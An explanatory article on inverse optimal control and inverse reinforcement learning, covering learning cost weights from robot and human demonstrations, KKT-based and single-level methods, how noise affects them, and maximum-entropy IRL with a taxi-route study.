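# Inverse optimal control: learning a cost function from demonstrations, planning with it, and where it fails to generalise

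## What does inverse optimal control try to learn from a demonstration?

Inverse optimal control (IOC) is a family of methods from control engineering and robotics for inferring an expert's aims from demonstrations, which are recordings of a person or a well-tuned controller doing a task. The methods learn a cost function, which assigns a number to each possible way of doing the task, with lower numbers being better, so that the expert's way gets the lowest number or close to it. A planner (a program that searches for the lowest-cost course of action) can then minimise the same function in situations the expert never demonstrated. Machine-learning researchers study largely the same problem under the name inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), and usually maximise a reward, which is the cost with its sign flipped. *An Invitation to Imitation* (Bagnell, 2015) describes uses including steering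 an off-road vehicle, placing a walking robot's feet and predicting which route a driver will take to the shops.

### A robot arm and a full cup

Suppose a robot arm has to carry a full cup of tea along a table, past a seated person. At time step $t$, the arm's *state* $x_t$ consists of its joint angles and joint speeds, which also determine the cup's position and tilt. The *control* $u_t$ is the command sent to the motors at that step. The *dynamics* are the rule $x_{t+1}=f(x_t,u_t)$ that gives the next state from the current state and control. This rule depends on the machine, so a heavier arm has a different $f$. A *trajectory* $\xi$ is the whole sequence of states and controls from picking the cup up to putting it down.

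An operator now steers the arm by remote control and takes the cup the long way, behind the person's chair. Something made the longer path worth it to her, and a cost function is a way of writing down what. It needs *features*, measurable quantities of a trajectory. Two will do here: $\phi_1$, the length of the cup's path in metres, and $\phi_2$, the number of seconds that the cup spends within half a metre of the person. The cost multiplies each feature by a *weight* and adds up the results:

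$$c_w(\xi)=w_1\phi_1(\xi)+w_2\phi_2(\xi).$$

If $w_1$ is 1, then $w_2$ is the number of extra metres that the operator would accept to avoid one second near the person.

Other demands on the arm cannot be traded off against anything. For example, the cup must not lean more than 15 degrees, or the tea will spill. A condition that a trajectory must satisfy at every step, whatever the cost, is a *hard constraint*. An engineer can approximate it with a *soft penalty*, which adds to the cost for every degree beyond 15. If the penalty is high, the arm will usually keep the cup within the limit, but it will still spill the tea if that shortens the path enough. *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (Chou, Berenson and Ozay, 2018) makes the same distinction for autonomous driving, where comfort and efficiency go into the cost, while avoiding collisions and driving legally are constraints.

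### The forward problem and the inverse problem

Finding the best trajectory for given weights is the *forward problem*, which is ordinary optimal control:

$$\min_{\xi}\; w_1\phi_1(\xi)+w_2\phi_2(\xi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad x_{t+1}=f(x_t,u_t)\;\text{ and }\; g(x_t,u_t)\le 0\;\text{ at every step},$$

with the start and the goal fixed. The function $g$ stands for the hard constraints; for the cup it is the lean minus 15 degrees. The *inverse problem* swaps the known and the unknown. Now the operator's trajectory $\xi^*$ is known, along with the dynamics, the constraints and the features, and the task is to find weights for which

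$$w_1\phi_1(\xi^*)+w_2\phi_2(\xi^*)\;\le\; w_1\phi_1(\xi)+w_2\phi_2(\xi)$$

for every other trajectory $\xi$ that the arm could have followed without breaking a constraint.

A made-up case with only three possible routes gives an idea of how much a demonstration reveals.

| Route | Length (m) | Time near the person (s) | Cost when $w_1=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight past | 1.0 | 2 | $1.0+2w_2$ |
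| Slight curve | 1.2 | 1 | $1.2+w_2$ |
| Behind the chair | 1.6 | 0 | $1.6$ |

The operator went behind the chair. For that route's cost of 1.6 to be no higher than the other two, we need $w_2\ge 0.4$, so this demonstration gives only a lower bound on $w_2$. On another day, boxes on the floor made the way round 3 metres long and left no room for the curve, and she went straight past. Then $1.0+2w_2\le 3.0$, so $w_2\le 1$. Together, the two recordings imply that she would go between 40 centimetres and a metre out of her way to spare the person one second.

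A planner can use the learned cost function at a table the demonstrator has never seen. Suppose one route is 0.8 metres long and keeps the arm near the person for one second, while another is 1.3 metres long and avoids the person entirely. With $w_2=0.7$, the routes cost 1.5 and 1.3, so the arm takes the longer one. A weight of 0.45 fits both demonstrations just as well but would make the arm take the shorter one.

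People are not perfect optimisers, so definitions of the problem usually allow slightly suboptimal demonstrations. Chou and colleagues accept any trajectory that satisfies the constraints and has a cost at most $1+\delta$ times the minimum. With $\delta=0.1$, the range for $w_2$ widens to roughly 0.25–1.15.

A real arm has infinitely many possible trajectories, so no method can compare them one at a time. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) avoids this problem with a version for finitely many states and actions. It requires the expert's action in each state to be at least as good as every alternative, counting everything that follows from it, and adds slack variables to allow for cases where the expert falls short. These conditions are linear in the unknowns, and the result is a convex quadratic programme, which standard solvers handle well.

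The engineer supplies nearly everything in this set-up except the weights, including the features. If the operator went behind the chair to avoid a lamp cable across the short route, and no feature records cables, the inference will still return a weight for time near the person. That weight will fit the recording perfectly but give the wrong explanation for the detour.

### Why infer a cost instead of copying the actions?

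A more direct way to learn from the operator is to record what she did in each state, train a regression model to predict the control from the state, and let the model drive the arm. Roboticists call this behaviour cloning, and it needs no cost function or planner. The trained model is a *policy*, a rule that maps states to controls.

It also has a well-known way of failing. Bagnell's example is a car in a video game, where a model learns from a person's driving to map screen images to steering angles. The model's errors are small, on the training images and also on images held back for testing, and the car still runs off the road. A slight steering error puts the car somewhere that the human driver rarely went. The model has seen few images from there, so its next error is likely to be worse. Suppose it errs with probability $\varepsilon$ at each step as long as it stays among the teacher's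 own states. Over $T$ steps one would hope for about $T\varepsilon$ mistakes. But an early mistake can spoil every step after it, and adding up $\varepsilon$ times the number of remaining steps gives about $T^2\varepsilon/2$. For 200 steps and an error rate of one in a thousand, that is 20 mistakes instead of 0.2. (This is the worst case. A system that settles back to the middle of the road by itself is much more forgiving.)

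With a cost function, if someone bumps the arm 20 centimetres off its path, the planner can recover by solving the forward problem again from the new position. This works even if the operator never had the arm in that position, provided that the cost still ranks the trajectories from there as she would. The whole method depends on this condition, and nothing so far guarantees it, because the weights are learned from the same few recordings that would be used to train a cloned policy.

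Drift can be reduced without giving up copying, which weakens it as an argument for learning a cost function. In DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), the learner drives, the teacher supplies the action she would have taken in each state the learner reaches, and the model trains again on the enlarged data set. Bagnell reports that in the driving game, plain copying failed three or four times a lap, and no amount of extra data fixed this. With the same number of examples from the teacher, DAgger quickly came close to zero failures. However, it requires a teacher who stays available to correct the learner.

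Bagnell's case for using costs is stronger for long tasks. Crusher, an off-road robot, drove thousands of kilometres over rough ground, typically with 0.5 to 10 kilometres between human-supplied waypoints. A rule that reacts only to current sensor readings is unlikely to get a vehicle across such terrain. Crusher had to plan, and a planner needs a cost for every patch of ground. Engineers used to write the code that assigned these costs by hand, and Bagnell reports that it went through more changes and took more engineering effort than any other piece of code. If an expert instead drives the vehicle between waypoints, IOC can look for the costs that give her route the lowest total cost.

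Copying can also fail when the expert and the robot have different bodies. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) points out that the expert's optimal policy may not be optimal for a machine with different dynamics, shape or abilities. Motor commands from one arm are no use on an arm twice as heavy, but a cost function that treats each second near the person as equivalent to 70 centimetres of travel still makes sense there. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, similarly note that a small change in the environment can make a learned policy unusable while the reward still applies.

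Bagnell states flatly that cost functions generalise more broadly than policies, so one should learn a cost and plan with it where possible, and copy the demonstrated behaviour only where planning takes too much computation. He cites earlier work for this claim and offers no comparison at that point. He also grants that cleverly blended libraries of recorded trajectories can generalise very broadly. The advantage of costs therefore seems best treated as a reasonable hope that could hold for some features and new settings and fail for others.

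### Kalman's question and the two names

The inverse problem is older than robot learning. In *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?*, Kalman (1964) started with a given controller instead of recordings of an expert, and asked for "all performance indices for which this control law is optimal" (a performance index is a cost function). He considered only linear systems with a single control variable, linear controllers, and quadratic costs.

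A simple example is a quantity $x$ that grows unless something pushes it back, $\dot x=x+u$, with the controller $u=-kx$. Let the cost be $\int (qx^2+u^2)\,dt$, where $q$ is the weight on distance from zero relative to control effort. The optimal gain is $k=1+\sqrt{1+q}$, which is 3 when $q=3$. Solving for $q$ gives $q=k^2-2k$, so a gain of 3 leads back to $q=3$. A gain of 1.5 also keeps the system stable, but it gives $q=-0.75$, which rewards distance from zero, so no sensible cost of this form makes that controller optimal.

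Kalman's general answer is that a stable controller is optimal exactly when its *return difference* has an absolute value of at least one at every frequency. The return difference is a signal of size one, sent into the feedback loop after the loop is cut, minus the signal that comes back. In the example, the condition reduces to $k\ge 2$.

The answer depends heavily on which costs we allow. Kreindler and Jameson (1972) allowed the quadratic cost to contain a product of state and control, and showed that every linear system whose feedback has no dynamics of its own is then optimal for some such cost. In the example with a gain of 1.5, the controller $u=-1.5x$ keeps the cost $(u+1.5x)^2$ at zero forever, but this cost only restates the controller. Calling a behaviour optimal is therefore informative only relative to a family of costs fixed beforehand. In the cup example, the choice of features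 fixes that family.

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell posed the problem for machine learning in 2000, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. They used Markov decision processes, which are models, not necessarily linear, with states, actions and random transitions. They characterised the set of all reward functions that make a given policy optimal, and derived three algorithms. Two need the entire policy, while the third needs only a finite set of observed trajectories, which is usually all a robot has. Ng and Russell wanted to teach machines skilled behaviour and to find out what natural systems optimise. Abbeel and Ng (2004) pursued the first of these aims in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, with an algorithm that may never recover the expert's unknown reward but finds a policy that scores close to the expert under it.

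Researchers in AI alignment, who try to get AI systems to pursue what people actually want, became interested in inverse optimal control because people act on many aims that nobody has managed to write down as an objective. Russell has proposed that machines might learn human values by observing what people do.

Researchers still use both "inverse optimal control" (IOC) and "inverse reinforcement learning" (IRL). Bagnell prefers IOC, the older name. He argues that a reinforcement learner does not know the dynamics, while the inverse methods typically assume they are known, so these methods invert optimal control. Chou and colleagues write "IOC/IRL" as a single term, and so do Yu, Feng and colleagues (2025) in *A Convex Optimization Approach to Model-Free Inverse Optimal Control with Provable Convergence*, who infer both a quadratic cost and the linear dynamics from one trajectory. Control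 theorists also use "inverse optimal" for a design method that involves no expert. Krstić and Bhan (2026), in *Families of Control-Cost-Parametrized Inverse-Optimal Universal Stabilizers*, describe classical inverse-optimal design as building a controller first and then identifying, if possible, a cost that it minimises.

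## How can cost weights be computed from the conditions for an optimal trajectory?

Calculus makes it possible to infer the weights without comparing the demonstration with every other trajectory. If a trajectory has the lowest cost, no slight change that respects the constraints can lower the cost. This condition can be written as a set of equations. Substituting the demonstrated trajectory into them leaves only the weights and a few helper variables unknown.

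### A path with one free point

Suppose a point travels from 0 to 1 in two hops and stops at $x$ on the way. The cost is $ax^2+b(1-x)^2$, so long hops are expensive, and the weights $a$ and $b$ set how expensive each one is. The best midpoint is where the derivative is zero:

$$2ax-2b(1-x)=0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad x=\frac{b}{a+b}.$$

A demonstrator stops at $x=0.25$. Putting that number into the derivative gives an equation for the weights, $0.5a-1.5b=0$, and therefore $a:b=3:1$.

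The cost is quadratic in $x$, but the equation is linear in $a$ and $b$. Setting $a=b=0$ solves it, but then every path has zero cost and is equally optimal. Analysts exclude this solution by *normalisation*, for example by fixing $a=1$ or by requiring $a+b=1$ (which gives 0.75 and 0.25 here). This loses nothing, because doubling both weights doesn't change the best midpoint. The pair $a=-3$, $b=-1$ also solves the equation, but it makes 0.25 the midpoint with the highest cost, since the derivative is zero at a maximum as well as at a minimum. Requiring the weights to be non-negative removes that solution.

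Measurement error directly affects the computed weights. If a camera measures the midpoint as 0.30, the equation becomes $0.6a-1.4b=0$, and $b/a$ rises from 0.33 to 0.43. An error of 5% of the path's length has changed the ratio by almost 30%. The new equation also has an exact solution, so the calculation doesn't reveal the error.

### Lagrange multipliers and the KKT conditions

If an obstacle keeps the midpoint at 0.4 or above, the best allowed midpoint for $a=3$ and $b=1$ is 0.4. The derivative of the cost there is $2.4-1.2=1.2$, not zero. Moving the midpoint left would still lower the cost, and only the obstacle prevents it.

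The *Lagrange multiplier* of a constraint measures this pressure as the rate at which the best achievable cost falls when the constraint is loosened slightly. Here it is 1.2. As a check, moving the limit from 0.40 to 0.39 lowers the best cost from 0.8400 to 0.8284, a drop of 0.0116, which is close to $1.2\times0.01$.

For a whole trajectory $\xi$, let $h(\xi)=0$ stand for the equality constraints (the dynamics at every step, the start and the goal) and $g(\xi)\le0$ for limits such as the 15-degree lean of the cup. Each equality gets a multiplier $\nu_j$ and each limit a multiplier $\lambda_k$. Under mild regularity conditions, every locally optimal trajectory then satisfies the *Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions*:

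| Condition | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Stationarity | $\sum_i w_i\nabla\phi_i(\xi)+\sum_j\nu_j\nabla h_j(\xi)+\sum_k\lambda_k\nabla g_k(\xi)=0$ | Any small change that would lower the cost runs into a constraint |
| Feasibility | $h(\xi)=0,\; g(\xi)\le0$ | The trajectory obeys the constraints |
| Sign | $\lambda_k\ge0$ | A limit can push in only one direction |
| Complementary slackness | $\lambda_k\,g_k(\xi)=0$ | A limit that the trajectory does not touch exerts no pressure |

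These equations can be very hard to solve for an unknown trajectory, but solving them for the weights is easier. Once the demonstration $\xi^*$ replaces $\xi$, every gradient in the stationarity condition is a list of known numbers, so the condition is linear in the weights and the multipliers together. Slackness sets the multiplier to zero for every limit the demonstration doesn't reach. A two-joint arm has four state variables (two angles and two speeds) and two motor commands. Over 100 steps, with two features and no limits reached, stationarity gives 600 linear equations for 402 unknowns (two weights and 400 multipliers for the dynamics).

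All this takes the constraints as known. In the obstacle example, a demonstration at 0.4 gives $0.8a-1.2b=\lambda$ with $\lambda\ge0$, which says only that $a$ is at least $1.5b$. An analyst who did not know about the obstacle would set $\lambda$ to zero and conclude that $a$ is exactly $1.5b$, when the true ratio was 3. (Researchers have also used the KKT conditions to infer unknown constraints, which is a separate problem.)

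### Three procedures

The oldest way to use a forward solver for the inverse problem is *bilevel search*:

1. Choose candidate weights.
2. Solve the forward problem with them.
3. Measure how far the predicted trajectory lies from the recorded one.
4. Adjust the weights and repeat until the distance stops shrinking.

In the midpoint example, equal weights predict a stop at 0.5, which is 0.25 away from the recorded stop. Weights of 0.7 and 0.3 predict a stop at 0.3, which is closer, and the search continues towards weights of 0.75 and 0.25. The drawback is that step 2 requires solving a full optimal control problem every time.

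*Inverse KKT* avoids the forward problem:

1. Insert the recording into the stationarity condition.
2. Find the normalised weights and the multipliers that bring the left-hand side as close to zero as possible.

The *residual* is what remains of the left-hand side. It is rarely zero for real demonstrations, because 600 equations in 402 unknowns generally have no exact solution unless the demonstration is optimal for the chosen features. Keshavarz, Wang and Boyd proposed minimising such residuals in 2011.

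Englert, Vien and Toussaint, in *Inverse KKT*, worked the idea out for robots that handle objects, with opening a door as one of their test tasks. Such tasks need hard constraints, because a gripper that only comes close to the handle cannot open the door. The engineer supplies the constraints and a set of candidate features. For any given weights, a formula supplies the multipliers that make the residual smallest, so the multipliers drop out of the search. In effect, the formula subtracts from the gradient of the cost whatever the active constraints could be holding back, and the procedure minimises the size of the remainder. That leaves

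$$\min_w\; w^\top\Lambda w\quad\text{subject to}\quad w\ge0,\;\sum_i w_i=1,$$

where the matrix $\Lambda$ depends only on the demonstrations, the features and the active constraints. This is a convex quadratic programme, so a standard solver finds its global minimum quickly. Without the condition that the weights sum to one, the answer would be $w=0$.

The number of weights can still become too large if each may change over time. Englert and colleagues give the example of 10 features over 300 steps, which makes 3,000 weights, and they reduce this number by tying weights at different steps together. Their formula for the multipliers also leaves out the sign condition. In the obstacle example, this means the obstacle could account for any slope, so the remainder is always zero and every pair of weights gets a perfect score. With the sign condition, the same demonstration would at least have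 ruled out ratios below 1.5.

*Inverse optimal control for deterministic continuous-time nonlinear systems* (Johnson, Aghasadeghi and Bretl, 2013) gives a continuous-time version. In continuous time, the multipliers of the dynamics form a curve over time, called the costate, and minimising the residual becomes a standard control problem followed by one least-squares fit. The method fixes one weight at 1 to exclude the zero solution. On a linear system with a quadratic cost, it took 4 seconds and solved no forward problems, while bilevel search took 280 seconds and solved 129. The times were 2 and 448 seconds on a unicycle model, and 1 and 95 seconds on a model of a bent elastic rod.

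With the perfect recordings used in these tests, the residual method recovered the weights almost exactly. Bilevel search on the linear system reproduced the trajectory very closely but had an error of about 0.07 in the weights, so a good fit to a trajectory does not guarantee good weights. Johnson and colleagues also added terms to the true cost that the features could not express. When these terms were large, the residual method did about as well as bilevel search and two older methods. As the terms shrank, it generally kept improving after the others had levelled off. Johnson and colleagues left noisy measurements for later work.

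The *single-level* method keeps the goal of bilevel search and changes how the solver reaches it:

1. Guess the weights and solve the forward problem once, to get a starting trajectory and its multipliers.
2. Let a solver change the weights, the trajectory and the multipliers all at the same time.
3. Make it minimise the distance between this trajectory and the recording, subject to the KKT conditions holding exactly.

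For the midpoint, this means choosing $a$, $b$ and $x$ together to minimise $(x-0.25)^2$, subject to $ax=b(1-x)$ and $a+b=1$.

Inverse KKT and the single-level method use the same equations but make different assumptions about why a recorded trajectory doesn't satisfy them exactly. Inverse KKT treats the recording as exact and allows the demonstrator to be slightly suboptimal, whereas the single-level method treats the demonstrator as optimal and allows small errors in the recording.

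### What noise does to each of them

With one misread midpoint, all three procedures give the same wrong answer. The difference appears when there are many recordings to average over. Suppose the demonstrator always stops at 0.25 and the camera adds random errors that average zero, with a standard deviation of 0.2. Fix $a=1$, so that the correct $b$ is 0.333. Bilevel and single-level searches fit the average reading, which settles at 0.25, so their estimate settles at 0.333. Minimising the squared residual over a very large number of recordings gives instead

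$$b=\frac{0.1875-0.2^2}{0.5625+0.2^2}\approx0.245.$$

More recordings will not remove this bias, because the residual contains the noisy reading multiplied by the unknown weight, and the squared errors do not average out. The estimator is therefore not *consistent*, meaning that it does not converge to the true value as data accumulate. With a standard deviation of 0.05 the estimate would converge to 0.327, so the bias depends heavily on the amount of noise. It also depends on the normalisation. With $a+b=1$ the bias vanishes in this example, but there is no reason to expect this in general.

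Real trajectories pose another problem because features often involve speeds and accelerations, which software must compute from recorded positions. If samples are 0.01 seconds apart and each joint angle has an independent error of 0.1°, subtracting neighbouring samples gives speeds with errors of about 14° per second, and the errors in acceleration are about 2,400° per second squared. Smoothing the data reduces these errors but also removes some of the real motion.

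Bečanović, Jovanović and Bonnet (2024) tested the single-level method under noise in *Reliability of Single-Level Equality-Constrained Inverse Optimal Control*. They simulated an arm with two one-metre links reaching from a hanging position to a target in front of the body in 1.2 seconds. The cost combined five candidate objectives: joint speeds, joint torques, hand speed, jerk at the joints and changes in torque. These produce visibly different movements. For instance, minimising torque makes the arm swing backwards first to pick up speed from gravity, while minimising hand speed takes the hand to the target in a straight line. They generated one optimal trajectory, added random noise to each joint angle at 11 levels from 0.1° to 10°, and tried to recover the weights, starting from a random guess.

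The error in the recovered trajectory grew in proportion to the noise, and few noise levels led to a large error in the weights. The single-level method took 0.549 seconds on average, while bilevel search took 8.240 seconds, 15 times as long. However, the bilevel search used no derivatives. Bečanović and colleagues note that it could use derivatives computed from the same KKT equations, but they did not time that version, so part of the speed-up may come from the derivatives rather than from merging the two levels.

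They are blunt about inverse KKT, which they say "should not be used as it is formulated currently". They did not run it themselves. Their case rests on other people's results, including a 2022 study by Colombel, Daney and Charpillet in which it made large errors on the motion of a two-joint robot with noise of only 0.1°, and a proof by Aswani, Shen and Siddiq that minimising KKT violations on noisy data is statistically inconsistent. They also complain that researchers who use inverse KKT rarely put the recovered weights back into the forward problem to see whether the original movement comes out. That is a fair complaint, because a small residual does not show that the resulting plan looks anything like the demonstration. Even Englert and colleagues describe a rival family, the maximum-entropy methods, as very robust by comparison. (These methods treat the demonstrator as choosing at random,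 with cheaper trajectories more likely.)

The evidence seems strong enough to justify avoiding plain residual minimisation on raw motion-capture data. It is much weaker evidence that the single-level method would do well on a real task, because the test used one simulated trajectory at a time, simple linear dynamics and no human data. Bečanović and colleagues call the results preliminary. The KKT conditions also hold at some trajectories that are not minima, so the solver could settle on one of these, though this did not happen in their simulations.

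A more serious restriction for the cup-carrying arm is that the method excludes inequality constraints, so it cannot include limits on the motors or along the path, such as the 15-degree limit on lean. Complementary slackness would require the solver to decide which limits the trajectory touches while it is still changing the trajectory, and each switch would break the smoothness that the solver relies on. Bečanović and colleagues argue that people seldom move near their limits in ordinary motions. This may be true of reaching for a cup, but it is less convincing for a demonstrator who carries a full one. Inverse KKT does accept known limits, so an engineer with noisy recordings and active limits has to choose between a method that handles the noise and one that handles the limits.

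### How much of a trajectory is enough?

Noise matters less when the recorded motion carries a lot of information about the weights. In the midpoint example, the weights are more sensitive to error near the ends of the path, where misreading 0.05 as 0.10 roughly doubles $b/a$, from 0.053 to 0.111. Numerical analysts call a problem badly *conditioned* when small errors in the data cause large errors in the answer.

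Overlapping features have the same effect. For some noise levels, Bečanović and colleagues recovered the trajectory well but the weights badly, which they attribute to features that rise and fall together, such as joint speed and jerk. Moving weight from one to the other hardly changes the best trajectory, so the solver returns whichever mix fits the noise slightly better. They suggest training on more than one movement.

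A test for whether the data suffice comes from Jin, Kulić and colleagues (2018), in *Inverse Optimal Control with Incomplete Observations*, who studied recordings that cover only part of a trajectory. Suppose the camera sees the arm only until it disappears behind the chair. The visible part of the motion already prepares for the hidden part, and an analyst who treats the last visible frame as the end of the task will attribute that preparation to the wrong features. The multipliers of the dynamics offer a way out. Everything that the future contributes to the visible equations passes through the multipliers at the end of the recording, one for each state variable. With $n$ state variables and $r$ features, the unknowns reduce to $r$ weights and $n$ multipliers, however long the hidden part is:

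$$H\begin{bmatrix}w\\ \lambda_{\text{end}}\end{bmatrix}=0.$$

Jin and colleagues call $H$ the recovery matrix. It depends on the observed states and controls, the dynamics and the features, and it gains new rows with each observation. Its *rank*, the number of independent equations it contains, shows where the analyst stands:

- If the rank is below $r+n-1$, several different weightings fit. More observations may help, but if two weightings explain the entire trajectory, no amount of it will separate them.
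- If the rank is exactly $r+n-1$, and the features include all those that matter, the weights are unique apart from their scale.
- If the rank reaches $r+n$, only the zero solution is left. This indicates that the list lacks a feature that matters, like the lamp cable that no feature recorded.

With real data the rank is never this clear, because noise makes almost any set of equations look independent. Jin and colleagues therefore compute the matrix's singular values, which measure how far it is from losing rank, and accept the weights once the second-smallest singular value is at least 100 times the smallest.

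On a small linear system whose motion dies out quickly, the recovery matrix needed about 20 observations to find the weights, wherever the recording started. Ordinary KKT methods needed about 25 when it started at the first step and about 60 when it started at the third. When it started later still, they settled on wrong weights, one of them negative, until the recording reached the end of the trajectory.

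On a simulated two-link arm with 2,000 time steps, an average of 65 steps was enough at the lowest noise level and 289 at the highest. At the middle noise level, adding four irrelevant features to the two correct ones raised the average from 101 steps to 414, with only a small loss of accuracy. The highest noise level had a standard deviation of 0.001, or about 0.06° for a joint angle, which is below the lowest level in the single-level test, so these good results do not contradict the reports that residual methods fail at 0.1°.

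### Estimators that converge to the right answer

Two recent papers prove consistency for nonlinear systems, each for a different kind of randomness. *Consistent inverse optimal control for discrete-time nonlinear stochastic systems* (Wang, Zhang and Ringh, 2025) covers systems that are themselves random but are observed perfectly. For example, someone might bump the arm, and the recording shows exactly where it ended up and what the operator did next. Such randomness is fairly harmless, since each recorded action is still the best one for the recorded state. A misread position is worse, because the recorded action was the best one for a different state.

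Their method replaces single trajectories with a condition on every state $x$ and control $u$. Let $V(x)$ be the lowest expected cost from state $x$ onwards, let $\alpha<1$ be a discount on future costs, and let $x'$ be the random next state. The quantity

$$\psi(x,u)=\sum_i w_i\varphi_i(x,u)+\alpha\,\mathbb{E}[V(x')]-V(x)$$

is the extra cost of choosing $u$ now instead of the best control, where $\varphi_i$ is the value of feature $i$ at a single step. It must be at least zero everywhere and exactly zero for what the expert does. The method searches for weights and a function $V$ that make the average of $\psi$ over the recorded data as small as possible while keeping it non-negative everywhere. This extends to continuous states the idea of requiring that the expert's action beat every alternative, and $V$ plays the part of the multipliers. If the cost were constant, $\psi$ could be zero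 everywhere, so a further condition requires its total over all states and controls to be at least 1.

These conditions, unlike the KKT conditions for a single trajectory, are sufficient as well as necessary, so a weighting that satisfies them makes the expert's behaviour globally optimal. Approximating $V$ and $\psi$ with polynomials keeps the problem convex, so it has no suboptimal local minima. Wang and colleagues prove that the violation of the optimality conditions shrinks to zero as the number of recordings and the degree of the polynomials grow. The weights converge to the true ones only if the true weights are unique up to scale. The proof assumes known dynamics, known features, starting states that cover the whole range of possible states, and an expert who always takes the same optimal action in the same state. It allows constraints only as a fixed range for each state variable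 and control.

*Consistent inverse optimal control for infinite time-horizon discounted nonlinear systems* (Wang, Ringh and Zhang, 2026) addresses misread positions. Its method first estimates the averages of powers and products of the true states and actions from the noisy ones, and then estimates the weights. The midpoint example shows why this can work. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 adds $0.2^2=0.04$ to the average of $x^2$. Subtracting 0.04 from that average before minimising the residual brings the estimate of $b$ back from 0.245 to 0.333.

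The correction requires knowing how noisy the camera is, so Wang and colleagues assume a known noise distribution, which an engineer could get by calibrating the sensors. They also assume known features and recordings long enough to include every state that the expert would visit with non-negligible probability. The 2026 result covers systems with deterministic dynamics, which the 2025 conditions rule out. Both proofs require an expert whose actions are exactly optimal, so neither covers a person who sometimes makes mistakes.

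## How is a cost learned when demonstrations are imperfect and the dynamics unknown?

The *maximum-entropy model*, which Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) introduced in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, allows for a demonstrator who sometimes makes mistakes. The probability that she picks a trajectory $\xi$ depends on its cost:

$$P(\xi)=\frac{1}{Z}\,e^{-c_w(\xi)},\qquad Z=\sum_{\xi'}e^{-c_w(\xi')}.$$

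The sum $Z$ runs over every trajectory the demonstrator could have taken, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. Trajectories with equal costs are equally likely, and each extra unit of cost divides the probability by $e$, or about 2.7. Mistakes that add little to the cost are therefore more common under this model than mistakes that add a lot.

### Two routes and the gradient

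Suppose route A has length 10 and risk 1, route B has length 8 and risk 3, and an expert takes A on 80% of her trips. If she were a perfect optimiser, she would mix the routes only if they cost exactly the same, and then nothing would explain her preference for A. Under the maximum-entropy model, $Z$ cancels when we divide one probability by the other:

$$\frac{P(A)}{P(B)}=e^{c(B)-c(A)}=e^{2(w_{\text{risk}}-w_{\text{length}})}=4.$$

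The risk weight minus the length weight is therefore $\ln(4)/2$, or about 0.69, though these trips leave the individual weights open.

Doubling all the weights would not change a perfect optimiser's choices, but it would raise the odds of this expert taking A from 4:1 to 16:1, so she would take it on 94% of her trips. The overall size of the weights therefore measures how consistently she chooses the lower-cost route.

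With more routes there is no such shortcut, so the usual method is to adjust the weights until the demonstrations are as probable as possible. For a linear cost, the log-probability of a demonstration $\xi^*$ is

$$\log P(\xi^*)=-\sum_i w_i\phi_i(\xi^*)-\log Z.$$

The derivative of $\log Z$ with respect to $w_i$ is

$$\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{\xi}-\phi_i(\xi)\,e^{-c_w(\xi)}=-\mathbb{E}_w[\phi_i],$$

where $\mathbb{E}_w[\phi_i]$ is the average value of feature $i$ over trajectories drawn from the model. The gradient is therefore

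$$\frac{\partial \log P(\xi^*)}{\partial w_i}=\mathbb{E}_w[\phi_i]-\phi_i(\xi^*),$$

the model's expected features minus the demonstrated ones. With several demonstrations, their average takes the place of $\phi_i(\xi^*)$. If the model's trajectories are riskier than the expert's, the risk weight goes up.

In the example, if both weights start at 1, both routes cost 11, so the model gives each a probability of 50%. Its average length is then 9 and its average risk 2, while the expert's averages are 9.6 and 1.4. The gradient is therefore −0.6 for length and +0.6 for risk. Adding half of it to the weights gives 0.7 for length and 1.3 for risk, which raises the probability of route A to 77%. With further steps, the weights converge to about 0.65 and 1.35.

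For a linear cost and deterministic dynamics, the log-probability has no local maxima below the global one where the search could get stuck. At the maximum, the expected features equal the demonstrated ones. Abbeel and Ng had already shown that if the true cost is linear in the same features, behaviour that matches the demonstrated average features also matches the demonstrated average cost, whatever the true weights are.

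Many distributions over behaviours usually match the expert's averages. Choosing the one with the highest entropy, which spreads probability most evenly, adds no preference beyond what the averages require. Suppose there is also a route C with length 9 and risk 2, and we know only that the expert averages 9.6 in length and 1.4 in risk. Taking A 80% of the time and B 20% fits these averages, and so does taking A 60% of the time and C 40%. The highest-entropy mixture that fits is 68% A, 24% C and 8% B, and it has exactly the form $e^{-c}/Z$. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* still teaches this method for problems in which no single reward explains the expert clearly better than the alternatives.

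### The sum over all trajectories

$Z$ is hard to compute because there are so many routes. A town of 10 by 10 blocks has 184,756 shortest routes between opposite corners, and a town of 20 by 20 blocks has about 138 billion. The gradient requires an average over all the routes, which must be recomputed every time the weights change.

When there are few enough states, dynamic programming gives the exact answer without listing any routes. Let $Z_s$ be the sum of $e^{-\text{cost}}$ over all routes from crossing $s$ to the goal. Ziebart and colleagues compute it backwards from the goal, because

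$$Z_s=\sum_{\text{roads } s\to s'}e^{-\text{cost of the road}}\,Z_{s'}.$$

Dividing each term by $Z_s$ gives the probability of taking that road. A forward pass from the start then uses these probabilities to compute how often each road is taken under the model, which gives the expected features. In the smaller town, the calculation covers 121 crossings instead of 184,756 routes.

Summing over whole routes also avoids a flaw in an older noise model, which sets the probability of each action by the cost of the best way to continue. Suppose three equally good routes lead to the goal, and two of them share their first road. The older model gives each of the two first roads a probability of 50%, so the lone route gets 50% and the others get 25% each. The backward pass gives the shared road twice the weight of the other road, so each route gets a third.

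To test the method, the team collected GPS data from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh over 12 weeks, covering more than 100,000 miles. They described the road network's more than 300,000 segments with 22 features, such as road type, speed, number of lanes and kinds of turn. They trained the model on a fifth of the usable trips, then used it to predict the routes of the other 7,403 from their start and end points. The predicted routes covered 78.8% of the distance driven, compared with 72.4% for a model that always chose the fastest route and 77.7% for the best version of the older noise model. The lead over that version is statistically significant but small. The models differed more in the probabilities they gave the recorded routes, which were about 2.9 times as high under the maximum-entropy model as under the older noise model, on a geometric average. To save time, the team summed over only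 a limited class of reasonably good routes during training, rather than every possible route.

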